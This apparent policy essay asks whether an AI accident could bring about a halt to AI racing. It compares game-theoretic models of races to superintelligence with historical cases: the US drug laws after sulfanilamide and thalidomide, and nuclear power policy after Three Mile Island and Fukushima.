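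The result changes if a player that holds back can count on its rival to do the same. Waiting is then worth zero, because nothing happens, and a player deploys only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π. Tan derives the same formula for a nuclear standoff in which both sides survive as long as neither strikes. In the example, the threshold is 37.5 before the accident and 62.5 after it. The warning shot therefore stops a player from deploying an AGI worth 50, which it would have deployed before the accident.

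Sharing the prize also helps. If the follower received 40% of the value, the point at which players want to lead would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan proposes agreements to share the prize, along with a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. He accepts that a warning shot could matter if it were severe enough to make governments adopt such measures. His pessimism is therefore about fear alone, and a disaster could still change the incentive if it led governments to adopt a ready policy, provided that the policy binds both rivals.

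In Tan's model, people also learn from a warning shot only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. A real accident would be more likely to raise their estimate of its probability, which lowers π, their confidence in safety. A lower π makes leading less attractive in his formula because the leader is less likely to collect the prize, but the effect is weak when the prize is large. In the example, confidence in safety would have to fall from 80% to below 20% before a player stopped wanting to lead.

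### A race in which fear helps

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fear would make a moratorium serve each state's own interest. In its model, two states choose either to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, or to pause. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused.

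Two conditions determine what a state does. In both conditions, s is the probability that a state that races and wins stays safe, which is 0.85, and q is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses. It equals (1 − s) divided by the level of uncertainty about the technology.

- A state pauses if its rival pauses, provided C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)q ÷ (1 − s) − 1.
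- It pauses even if its rival races, provided C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q ÷ (1 − s) − 1.

For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race with uncertainty at 0.1 (the lower of the paper's two example levels), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever its rival does. Both thresholds fall when the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology more uncertain. They are higher for a state that is behind, because q is larger, so it must fear losing control more than the leader does before it will pause.

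One player's restraint has no effect on the danger in Tan's model, but it reduces the danger in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In the latter, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and the outcome is safe if it wins. Pausing alone therefore cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and that reduction matters more the worse a catastrophe would be. If both states pause, the chance falls to zero. Tan's comparison between leading and following does not include this option.

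A state that has "paused" can still build superintelligence first, so their moratorium is closer to a slowdown than a halt. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, catastrophe would be 15% likely whether or not the state joined the race. C would then cancel out, as D does for Tan, and no state would stop alone, however much it feared catastrophe.

Two states might still stop together. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, shows this with a simpler game in which the status quo continues if neither side builds superintelligence. If one state stops, the other must choose between the status quo and a gamble that ends in either victory or doom. If doom is as bad as victory is good, stopping is the better choice once the probability of doom passes 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. If the rival keeps building,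 a state always does better by building too.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and both players prefer the one in which they cooperate, but each will cooperate only if it trusts the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly described the competition between states as a trust dilemma.

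So the severity of a catastrophe affects the decision to race only if the rival would also stop. Fear can make an agreement worth keeping, but each side still needs reason to believe that the other will keep it. The LessWrong essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as victory is good, they should already prefer a mutual stop, and they probably keep racing because they lack assurance that their rivals would stop too. They may also value victory more than the essay assumes. One commenter observed that superintelligence might let an individual live almost forever instead of dying of old age.

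Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived costs are rising. They cite opinion polls, new government AI safety institutes and some of the 2023 events that Barnett cited. This is good evidence that concern is growing, but weaker evidence that any government is near the threshold.

### When a disaster makes the prize look bigger

An accident can also show how powerful AI has become. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this point in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to take its dangers seriously would also see that being months behind could leave them behind permanently. He therefore expected any arms-control agreement to be extremely unstable.

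The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show how this could undo the effect of fear. Suppose two equal states put the harm from losing control at 1 and the winner's advantage at 0.7. The lower threshold is then about 0.8, so they can sustain a mutual pause. A disaster raises the perceived harm to 1.5, but also persuades both states that the winner would take everything. The threshold rises to 1.6, and the pause is no longer stable even though both states are more frightened than before. Americans in 1957 saw the Soviet satellite Sputnik mainly as a sign of a rival's strength, whereas fallout from nuclear tests endangered both sides and helped bring about the 1963 test ban. In 2026 many American politicians feared losing to China.

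### How rivals could trust each other to stop

The models so far treat racing as a single choice, but rivals can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that do this continuously, where the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint. When it is moderate, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable. When it is high, keeping pace is still stable but racing forever is not. Contrary to Tan, their results suggest that a race already under way can slow if the risk is high enough, although firms that keep pace with safety research would still advance.

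When the perceived risk is moderate, a firm that slows down gains only if its rival then slows down too. In one example, a leader earns 0.340 if it slows while its rival keeps racing, and 0.345 if it races on. A disaster that raised the perceived risk from low to moderate would therefore make restraint possible but would not by itself cause it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh found that at moderate risk, firms can sustain restraint only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough, because a firm that hides its work can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), found that if monitoring is too weak, two firms may race to certain ruin even though either would stop immediately if it learned that the other had stopped.

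Monitoring may also have to improve for as long as a halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start of a halt, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But computing power keeps growing during the halt, so two years later the follower would need less than six months. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The agreement benefits both countries partly by lowering the risk of catastrophe, so greater fear of one should make both willing to pay for more monitoring.

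### Why the same accident persuades some people and not others

These models mostly take beliefs about danger as given. Prior concern matters because people's beliefs after a disaster depend partly on what they believed before it.

Suppose one official thinks there is a 1% chance that a race to superintelligence would end in catastrophe, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Then an accident happens that both consider ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten. The first official's odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The second's rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%.

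In the LessWrong game, someone who considers doom three times as bad as victory is good would support a mutual halt once the probability of doom passed 25%. If both officials held that view, the second would support a halt after the accident, and the first would remain well below the threshold. If they considered doom nine times as bad, the threshold would be 10%, and the accident would change neither official's position, because the second would already have supported a halt and the first would still fall just short.

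This is better evidence that prior concern affects the response than that a halt requires it. An accident 33 times likelier if the danger is real would raise even the first official's estimate of the probability of danger to 25%. Alternatively, a second accident as informative as the original one would raise it to about 50%, although the second would count for less if both had the same cause.

Like the man and woman in the earlier example, people may also disagree about how strong the evidence is. An official who thinks all new software fails now and then might consider the accident only twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Another might find it reassuring that engineers contained the accident quickly.

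| How likely the accident seems if the danger is real, compared with if it is not | Starting at 1% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely | 9% | 71% |
| Twice as likely | 2% | 33% |
| Half as likely | 0.5% | 11% |

An official who starts at 20% passes the 25% threshold even if the accident seems only twice as likely, but one who starts at 1% does not pass it in any of these cases.

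A halt can bind both rivals only if each government passes its threshold. If officials start at 20% in one country and 1% in the other, the same accident could lead one government to ask for an agreement and the other to see a chance to get ahead. Concern may matter most in the country that is behind, because in Roussel and colleagues' model that country needs the stronger reason to stop.

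## American drug laws after sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Twice in the twentieth century, the US Congress passed a major drug law within a year of news that a medicine had killed or maimed people. Each time, a reform bill had already stalled in Congress. Drug companies went on developing new medicines after both laws, so these cases can't show directly whether a halt requires prior concern. But they are unusually well documented, and the records show who was worried before each disaster and which of their aims Congress adopted afterwards.

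### The bill to replace the 1906 law

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products but did not require companies to test medicines before selling them. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the labelling rules covered only what a drug was, not what its maker claimed it could cure. Congress banned false claims on labels the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to deceive (Lehnhard, 1973, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*).

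Officials began the push for a new law. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary...* (Junod, 2018), a speech about the resulting law, describes how Walter Campbell, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture, in early 1933. They were supposed to discuss lead arsenate residues on fruit, but Campbell left with permission to draft a replacement for the whole Act. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill that year.

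The FDA also looked for allies. It hired Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter, to explain the old law's failings, and it assembled an exhibition of dangerous and fraudulent products that a reporter called the "American Chamber of Horrors". Lamb's book of the same title helped win over many women's groups. According to the FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, investigative journalists and consumer organisations also pressed a reluctant Congress to act.

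Concern had therefore spread well beyond a few officials, though there is little direct evidence of what most Americans thought. Even so, the bill was still stalled in 1937 after years of hearings. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had already caused deaths and blindness, and cinchophen, which doctors recommended for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. These harms came gradually, and they did not lead Congress to pass the bill, even though it had organised supporters.

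### Six gallons of elixir

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. The company shipped 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country.

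Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were in severe pain for one to three weeks before they died. The FDA usually gives the death toll as 107, while The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 105 (71 adults and 34 children). Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles, and patients drank only about six of the 240 gallons. Junod cites an estimate that the full amount could have killed more than 4,000 people.

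The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none, so it was mislabelled. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. The company paid a $26,000 fine, and its owner denied any responsibility. Campbell complained publicly that his agency had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and called for a law requiring all medicines to be safe. The cause of the disaster was unusually clear, since a single company had put a poison in a single product and the existing law allowed it.

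The drafters soon added to the bill a requirement that manufacturers send the FDA reports of their safety tests before selling a new drug. A manufacturer could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within a set time. Junod and Ballentine both describe this as a response to the deaths. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the FDA a former agency employee reviewed in the magazine Asterisk, argues that the agency had for some time wanted the power to approve drugs. Both accounts may be right, because the agency could have wanted a power it did not expect Congress to grant.

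Carpenter also doubts that the deaths alone moved Congress to act. According to the Asterisk review, the press gave the poisonings limited coverage at first because most of the victims were African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a government report highlighted the death of a young white girl. Even then, the bill seemed to be stalling again in the Senate. Lamb later recalled that one of the last senators holding out was enraged by a rumour that a studio was planning a film about the poisonings, perhaps with Shirley Temple as a dying child. Junod, who found the story in Lamb's papers, isn't sure it is true. President Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938.

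### Hearings about prices

The next major reform began with worry about the cost of drugs. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes how, by the late 1950s, prescriptions were straining household budgets and the Federal Trade Commission had investigated the antibiotics industry. In late 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired a subcommittee on monopolies, opened hearings on drug prices. He wanted more competition among manufacturers, and his most controversial proposal was to change how patent law applied to prescription drugs.

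FDA officials did not think the hearings had much to do with them. One of them, Winton Rankin, recalled in an interview (National Library of Medicine, *Winton Rankin*, 1974) that the agency knew drug companies were lying to doctors but had assumed doctors were too smart to be misled. Kefauver's witnesses showed otherwise. Kefauver then asked the FDA what it wanted in a new law, and his 1961 bill included some of its suggestions. The agency also recommended requiring manufacturers to prove efficacy, meaning that a drug works. Some of its doctors objected that a government agency could not judge this. Rankin said nobody had expected the efficacy provision to pass.

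The Kennedy administration had other priorities. Wilbur Cohen, who managed health legislation for it, said in the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that the patent question had been "problem number 37" when he took office. Kefauver's own subcommittee removed most of the patent provisions in the spring of 1962. Cohen then negotiated with a lawyer for the drug companies and staff of conservative senators, and they agreed on amendments that weakened the bill further. Kefauver learned of this only when another senator proposed 12 amendments in a subcommittee meeting, and he denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. Cohen argued in his defence that Kefauver did not have the votes. By early summer, people in Washington expected the bill to die.

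### A disaster that mostly happened elsewhere

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts their number worldwide at more than ten thousand. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when the Merrell company's American application reached Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had recently joined the FDA.

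Under the 1938 Act, Merrell could have begun selling the drug if the FDA had missed its deadline. Kelsey found the application deficient and kept refusing to approve it, despite heavy pressure from the company. The safety rule Congress added after the elixir deaths therefore spared the United States most of the harm from thalidomide.

However, the Act exempted research, and Merrell had supplied the drug to doctors as an experimental treatment. About 20,000 Americans took it. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an FDA display, gives 17 cases of birth defects in the United States, while Lehnhard cites a 1962 survey that found nine.

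Most Americans learned about this in July 1962, when the Washington Post reporter Morton Mintz published an article calling Kelsey a "heroine" for keeping the drug off the market. Kefauver's subcommittee had given him the story. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls this "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation." In August President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal and sent the Senate seven amendments that strengthened the bill. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress* lists the House vote on the final version as 347 to 0. Kennedy signed the bill on October 10.

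Time's *New Drug Law* (1962) attributed the law to national shock and panic that "it might happen here", rather than to Kefauver's three years of hearings. The public had worried about drug prices, but there is little sign that it was as alarmed about drug safety before July. This is evidence that a disaster can create public concern, even among people who know of it only from the news. But Kefauver's staff had been working on the issue for years, and they helped decide when the public heard the story and who its heroine was.

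### What Congress kept

Only some of the provisions in the two laws dealt with the problems that the disasters had exposed.

| Provision | Did the disaster expose the problem? | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **1938:** Safety tests before a new drug goes on sale | Yes; nobody had tested the elixir | Added to the drafts after the deaths |
| **1938:** Federal control of cosmetics and medical devices | No | An FDA aim from 1933 |
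| **1962:** Stricter rules for experimental drugs | Yes; Americans received thalidomide this way | The Senate added power to require animal tests after the news broke |
| **1962:** No sale until the FDA approves | Partly; a missed deadline would have let thalidomide through | An FDA complaint about the 1938 Act |
| **1962:** Proof that a drug works | No | Recommended by the FDA before the news broke |
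| **Not enacted:** Patent changes to lower prices | No | Kefauver's main aim |

The efficacy requirement changed medicine more than any other part of the law, though it had the least to do with thalidomide, which harmed unborn children. Rankin still had no doubt that thalidomide "got the efficacy provision in the law". Critics have used this mismatch against the law. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA already had power over safety and that the main changes concerned effectiveness. This understates how much Congress did about safety, since the law also tightened the rules on human trials, required companies to report harmful side effects, and let the government immediately suspend approval of a drug that posed an imminent hazard.

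*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls both laws examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". Panic may explain the unanimous votes but not the laws' contents, because officials had recommended the efficacy rule before the panic. The paper is more persuasive about animal testing. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the new tests could have missed the danger that prompted them.

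Kefauver did not get the lower drug prices he had wanted most. The newspaper report *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill* described a unanimous vote and the defeat of his last attempt to push prices down. Time expected the law to make little difference to the leading drug companies, whose standards were already high. So the disaster rescued the parts of the bill that powerful companies could accept, but not the part that threatened their profits. A halt to AI development would be more like the price provisions, since it would cost the leading companies a great deal.

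According to an article in the magazine Distillations, Congress has also given the FDA too little money to carry out each major drug reform, including the one in 1962.

### If there had been no bills

Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main cause of American drug policy, because they shaped how the public understood each crisis. Historians have often said that tragedy led to public outcry, which led to new laws. Carpenter examined that account in an article he co-wrote about the 1938 Act, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), and he rejects the idea that catastrophe alone produced the policy. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, similarly warns that attention to a single notorious drug can hide the institutional history behind a reform.

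People close to the events thought both the disaster and the preparation mattered. Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Rankin and Cohen, judged that Congress would probably have passed nothing in 1962 without thalidomide. Rankin thought the country might have got a weaker law in the late 1960s without Kefauver's hearings. Cohen said that after the scandal Congress could have passed a bill that simply declared "We're against thalidomide", and that the earlier negotiations had determined what it passed instead. Both men had worked on the legislation and had reason to consider it important, but the record supports them, since Congress could hardly have written such a detailed law in three months. The evidence for 1938 is weaker. Junod finds it difficult to say how long the Act would have taken without public support, or whether it could have passed at all.

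Other countries provide a rough test. *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* notes that thalidomide inspired laws elsewhere that required proof of safety and efficacy. Britain set up a voluntary system for reviewing new drugs in 1963 and passed its Medicines Act in 1968. West Germany, where a company had developed thalidomide and thousands of children were born with deformities, did not require proof of efficacy until 1976. Both countries suffered far more than the United States but took longer to pass comparable laws. This fits the idea that the American bill mainly affected the speed of the response, and that a bad enough disaster eventually leads to regulation even without such a bill. But Britain and West Germany also had different legislatures and drug industries, and they could copy the American law by the time they acted.

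## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

American drug companies kept developing medicines after both of the laws described above. Nuclear power is a closer example of a halt, because a few governments have closed working reactors or abandoned plans to build new ones. Its accidents also allow a better comparison, because people in dozens of countries heard about each one within days and already held very different views of nuclear power.

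### The accident in Pennsylvania

On March 28, 1979, the cooling system failed on one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose well below that of a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no clear rise in cancer that radiation could explain, though some researchers dispute this. A presidential commission concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress.

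About 140,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island. The state's governor had advised pregnant women and small children living closest to the plant to leave, and officials contradicted one another about the danger. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, also attributes the departures partly to *The China Syndrome*, a film about a fictional reactor accident and cover-up that had opened 12 days before the accident. In one scene, a character warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Nobody knows how many people left because of the film, but it at least gave the public and reporters a ready-made story about what the company might be hiding.

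Concern about nuclear power was much older than the film. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier research on American opinion, which found that negative press coverage had overtaken positive coverage by the late 1960s. Public support was high throughout that decade but began to fall in the mid-1970s, and opponents became a majority in the 1980s. On this evidence, the accident reinforced a trend that had begun several years before.

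### An industry already in trouble

American electricity companies had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, although people often blame the accident for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. In arguing about AI, lc relied on a version of this claim.

| Year | Reactors ordered in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1973 | About 40 |
| 1974 | 28 |
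| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976 | 3 |
| 1977 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 |
| 1979 | 0 |

After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Interest rates rose, and reactors cost far more to build than planned.

The accident still hurt the industry. The Option Space points out that companies cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and that the government approved no new ones until 2012. The regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, which raised costs. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But companies also finished many of the plants they had already ordered, and the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990. Orders had collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused the collapse, though it probably made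 it harder for orders to recover.

Austria is a clearer example of a country stopping nuclear power, and no accident prompted it. In November 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to open a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it has never operated. Concern was enough by itself, though Austria had no other nuclear plants to give up.

### Sweden's referendum

Swedes were already arguing about nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The leader of the Centre Party had become prime minister in 1976 after campaigning against it, and his coalition broke up over the issue two years later. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, supported nuclear power and had resisted calls for a referendum. A week after the accident, with an election due in September, they agreed to hold one.

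Nohrstedt, a Swedish political scientist, tested whether politicians made this decision because they had learned something from the accident that changed their view of reactors, or because they were protecting their political interests. His thesis, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*, draws on internal government documents and finds that political interests mattered more. A referendum allowed the Social Democrats to keep a divisive subject out of the election campaign. Polling also fits this explanation, since research cited by Bauer and colleagues found that opinion in Sweden and France became more favourable to nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

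In March 1980, Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in which all three options promised to end it eventually. Two options, which together won 58% of the vote, let Sweden first finish the reactors it was building. The third, which won 39%, would have closed every reactor within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for the last closure. In the meantime, the number of reactors in operation doubled from six to twelve. Ten were still running in 2010, and parliament voted that year to allow new ones, as *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg 2017) describes.

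Prior concern about nuclear power made a large political difference in Sweden. After the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power, while France sent observers to Pennsylvania, held no such vote and kept building reactors rapidly. But the Swedish dispute mattered because it threatened politicians at an election, and it led to a promise to end nuclear power in thirty years, which later politicians could withdraw.

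### Fukushima in four countries

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. About 45 minutes later, waves of up to 15 metres hit the plant, which was built to withstand 5.7 metres, and flooded its backup generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Roughly 20,000 people died, nearly all of them from the earthquake and tsunami. By 2013 the World Health Organization had observed no short-term physical harm from radiation.

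Governments responded very differently, as the comparison of Germany, Britain, France and Japan shows.

| | Germany | Britain | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion before | 73% opposed new reactors (2005) | More favourable than in Japan | 66% opposed new reactors (2005) | 76% opposed new reactors (2005) |
| Parties | Greens in the national parliament since 1983 and in government from 1998 to 2005 | Main parties accepted new reactors; one Green member of parliament | Both main parties had long supported nuclear power | Governing party planned to expand nuclear power |
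| Nuclear share of electricity | More than a fifth | About a sixth | About three quarters | About 30% |
| Reactors closed | Eight at once, the last in 2023 | None because of the accident | None at once; two in 2020 | All offline by May 2012; some restarted |
| Plans for new reactors | None | Kept | Kept the one it was building | Suspended |

The figures for 2005 come from GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), which repeated the question after the accident. By then opposition to new reactors had reached 90% in Germany, 84% in Japan and 83% in France. Six years separate the two polls, so some of the change may have come before Fukushima. Even so, French opinion was fairly close to German opinion both before and after the accident, yet the French government did much less, so widespread public concern was not enough to produce a strong political response. In 2015 France passed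 a law to reduce nuclear power to half of its electricity by 2025, but later governments postponed the target and then dropped it.

In Britain, UKERC's *Survey into public perceptions of nuclear energy before and after the Fukushima* found no significant change in public opinion, with about a third of people favourable to nuclear power. PoliticsHome's *Where was the ‘Fukushima effect’?* reports that opposition had even fallen, and that the research centre's lead researcher had expected a bigger effect. *Climate policies after Fukushima* describes the British debate as muted and finds essentially no change in policy. In July 2011 Parliament approved a list of eight sites where companies could build new reactors.

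Japan went furthest at first, despite lacking a strong anti-nuclear party. Its reactors went offline one by one for routine inspections, and local leaders would not agree to restart them. In September 2012 the government announced that it would give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. It lost an election three months later, and in 2014 its successor approved an energy plan that kept nuclear power. Reactors that met new safety rules began to restart in 2015. The Fukushima accident stopped nearly all of Japan's reactors for several years even though there had been little organised opposition beforehand, but no party or law kept them closed. The Japanese public had already been worried about nuclear power, however, so Japan does not show that a disaster can have this effect where there was no prior concern.

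China provides a better test of whether the response depended on earlier public concern. In a survey taken soon after the Fukushima accident, 84% of Chinese respondents recalled having supported nuclear power before it. The government still suspended approvals for new reactors within a week of the earthquake. It resumed them in late 2012, and work on most of the reactors already under construction continued throughout. China therefore slowed its nuclear expansion despite little public concern beforehand, although officials may have had worries of their own.

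### Germany's second phase-out

Germany is the only one of the four countries that closed its reactors for good, and it had largely decided to do so before Fukushima. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a student thesis on the policy, dates the country's anti-nuclear movement to the mid-1970s and says that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both revived it. The Greens grew partly out of this movement. Their coalition government with the Social Democrats agreed with the electricity companies to limit each reactor's lifetime, and parliament made the agreement law in 2002. Under that law, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

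In late 2010, Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and liberals extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. The extension was unpopular. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% of Germans favoured a complete phase-out in an August 2010 poll. On March 14, 2011, three days after the earthquake, the figure was 71%. The accident therefore added at most 9 points to an existing majority.

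That same day, Merkel announced safety checks on all 17 reactors and a temporary shutdown of the oldest. She also appointed an ethics commission to consider the future of nuclear power. By the summer, parliament had voted to keep eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The final closing date was close to the one in the 2002 law, so the accident in effect led Germany to restore a policy that the government had weakened a few months earlier.

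Researchers disagree about why Merkel changed course. She said she did so because even a country as advanced as Japan had failed to control the risks. Some scholars accept that she and other leading politicians changed their beliefs. *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) argues that electoral competition is a more plausible explanation. The state of Baden-Württemberg, which the Christian Democrats had governed for 58 years, was due to vote on March 27. In her memoirs, Merkel mentions this election and a 45-kilometre human chain of protesters between Stuttgart and a nearby nuclear plant. Campaigners had planned the chain before the accident, and it took place the day after the earthquake.

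Merkel may have hoped to save the state election, but the Greens and Social Democrats won it. She may have had a longer-term aim, since nuclear power was the Greens' best issue and adopting their position took it away from them. Schneider admits that nobody can know what the politicians privately thought. His evidence includes Markus Söder, a Bavarian minister who called early for a shutdown and then changed his positions several times before elections. Söder's record is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of Merkel's motives.

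Prior concern plays a different role in each explanation. If Merkel learned from Fukushima, the accident persuaded a leader who had considered the risk acceptable. If she was responding to voters, their existing opposition mattered because the accident made it more salient just before an election. In either case, a less worried country would probably not have had a phase-out law to return to.

### What moved public opinion

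Studies of many countries can help show whether accidents frighten people who were not worried before. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) used a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan, from March and April 2011. Support for nuclear power fell on average from 51% to 46.5%, but it fell by 14 percentage points in China and by 12 in South Korea, where 87% had been in favour. Evidently, people who favour a technology can change their minds quickly.

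The survey reminded people of the accident and then asked what they had thought before it. The reminder and the reliance on memory could both distort the answers, and the researchers think people probably overstated how much their views had changed.

Latré and colleagues also tested whether the reaction was stronger where nuclear power was already a live issue, using the construction of new reactors as a rough indicator. In countries that were building them, the accident reduced the odds that a person supported nuclear power by about a quarter more than elsewhere. But this difference disappeared when they left out China and Russia. The strength of the reaction did not depend significantly on how much nuclear power a country used or how free its press was. Distance from Japan seemed to matter, but only because of a few Asian countries.

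Bauer and colleagues collected polls from before and after Fukushima, so they did not have to rely on people's memories. They measured acceptance of nuclear power as the share in favour among people who expressed a view. Across 23 countries, the accident lowered acceptance by about 9 percentage points. In the 11 countries with enough data, the fall in acceptance after Chernobyl in 1986 strongly predicted the fall after Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. The reaction to Three Mile Island did not predict the reaction to Fukushima at all.

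Bauer and colleagues attribute this to cultural memory, meaning that a society interprets a new accident through the stories it tells about old ones. The result fits the view that prior concern affects the size of a response. However, it is based on only 11 countries, and some lasting feature of a country, such as how its newspapers cover nuclear power, could explain both reactions. The same study found a weak tendency for acceptance to fall further where it had been higher. This may be partly because a country with more supporters has more people who can stop being supporters.

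Individuals seem to respond differently from countries. Poortinga (2014), in a presentation on public responses to nuclear accidents, cites evidence that people who favoured nuclear power were less likely than others to change their attitudes after Chernobyl. He also describes a rebound in opinion once an accident fades from the news. The pressure on a government to act can therefore disappear if it waits.

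In Germany, government action may have had the same calming effect. Goebel and colleagues used a long-running survey that interviews the same households every year and happened to reach about half of its respondents before the 2011 accident and half after it. Environmental concern rose by about 20% after the accident, then fell by roughly the same amount after the phase-out bill passed. In one of their estimates, the accident increased the share of people who sympathised with the Greens by only 1.7 percentage points, though even that could matter in a close election.

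### Elections, alternatives and owners

Opinion explains only part of what governments did. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) compared 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. They suggest, as hypotheses for later research, that policy is more likely to change when protesters agree with the general public and have powerful political allies, and that intense protest is more likely where campaigners can build on an existing debate and organisations. Germany met all these conditions. France had a sceptical public, but its campaigners had weaker allies.

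The timing of elections clearly helped in Germany and Sweden, but it can't be the whole explanation. France elected François Hollande president in 2012 after he promised to reduce the country's dependence on nuclear power, yet only the modest law of 2015 followed. Electoral rules may matter as much as timing, since proportional representation gave the German Greens dozens of seats while Britain's system gave its Greens one.

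The ease of replacing nuclear power is a stronger rival explanation. France would have had to find a new source for three quarters of its electricity. Germany had plenty of coal, good grid connections to its neighbours and a growing supply of wind and solar power. But Britain depended on nuclear power even less than Germany did, and it chose to build more. Ease of replacement seems to have made a phase-out possible without leading governments to choose one.

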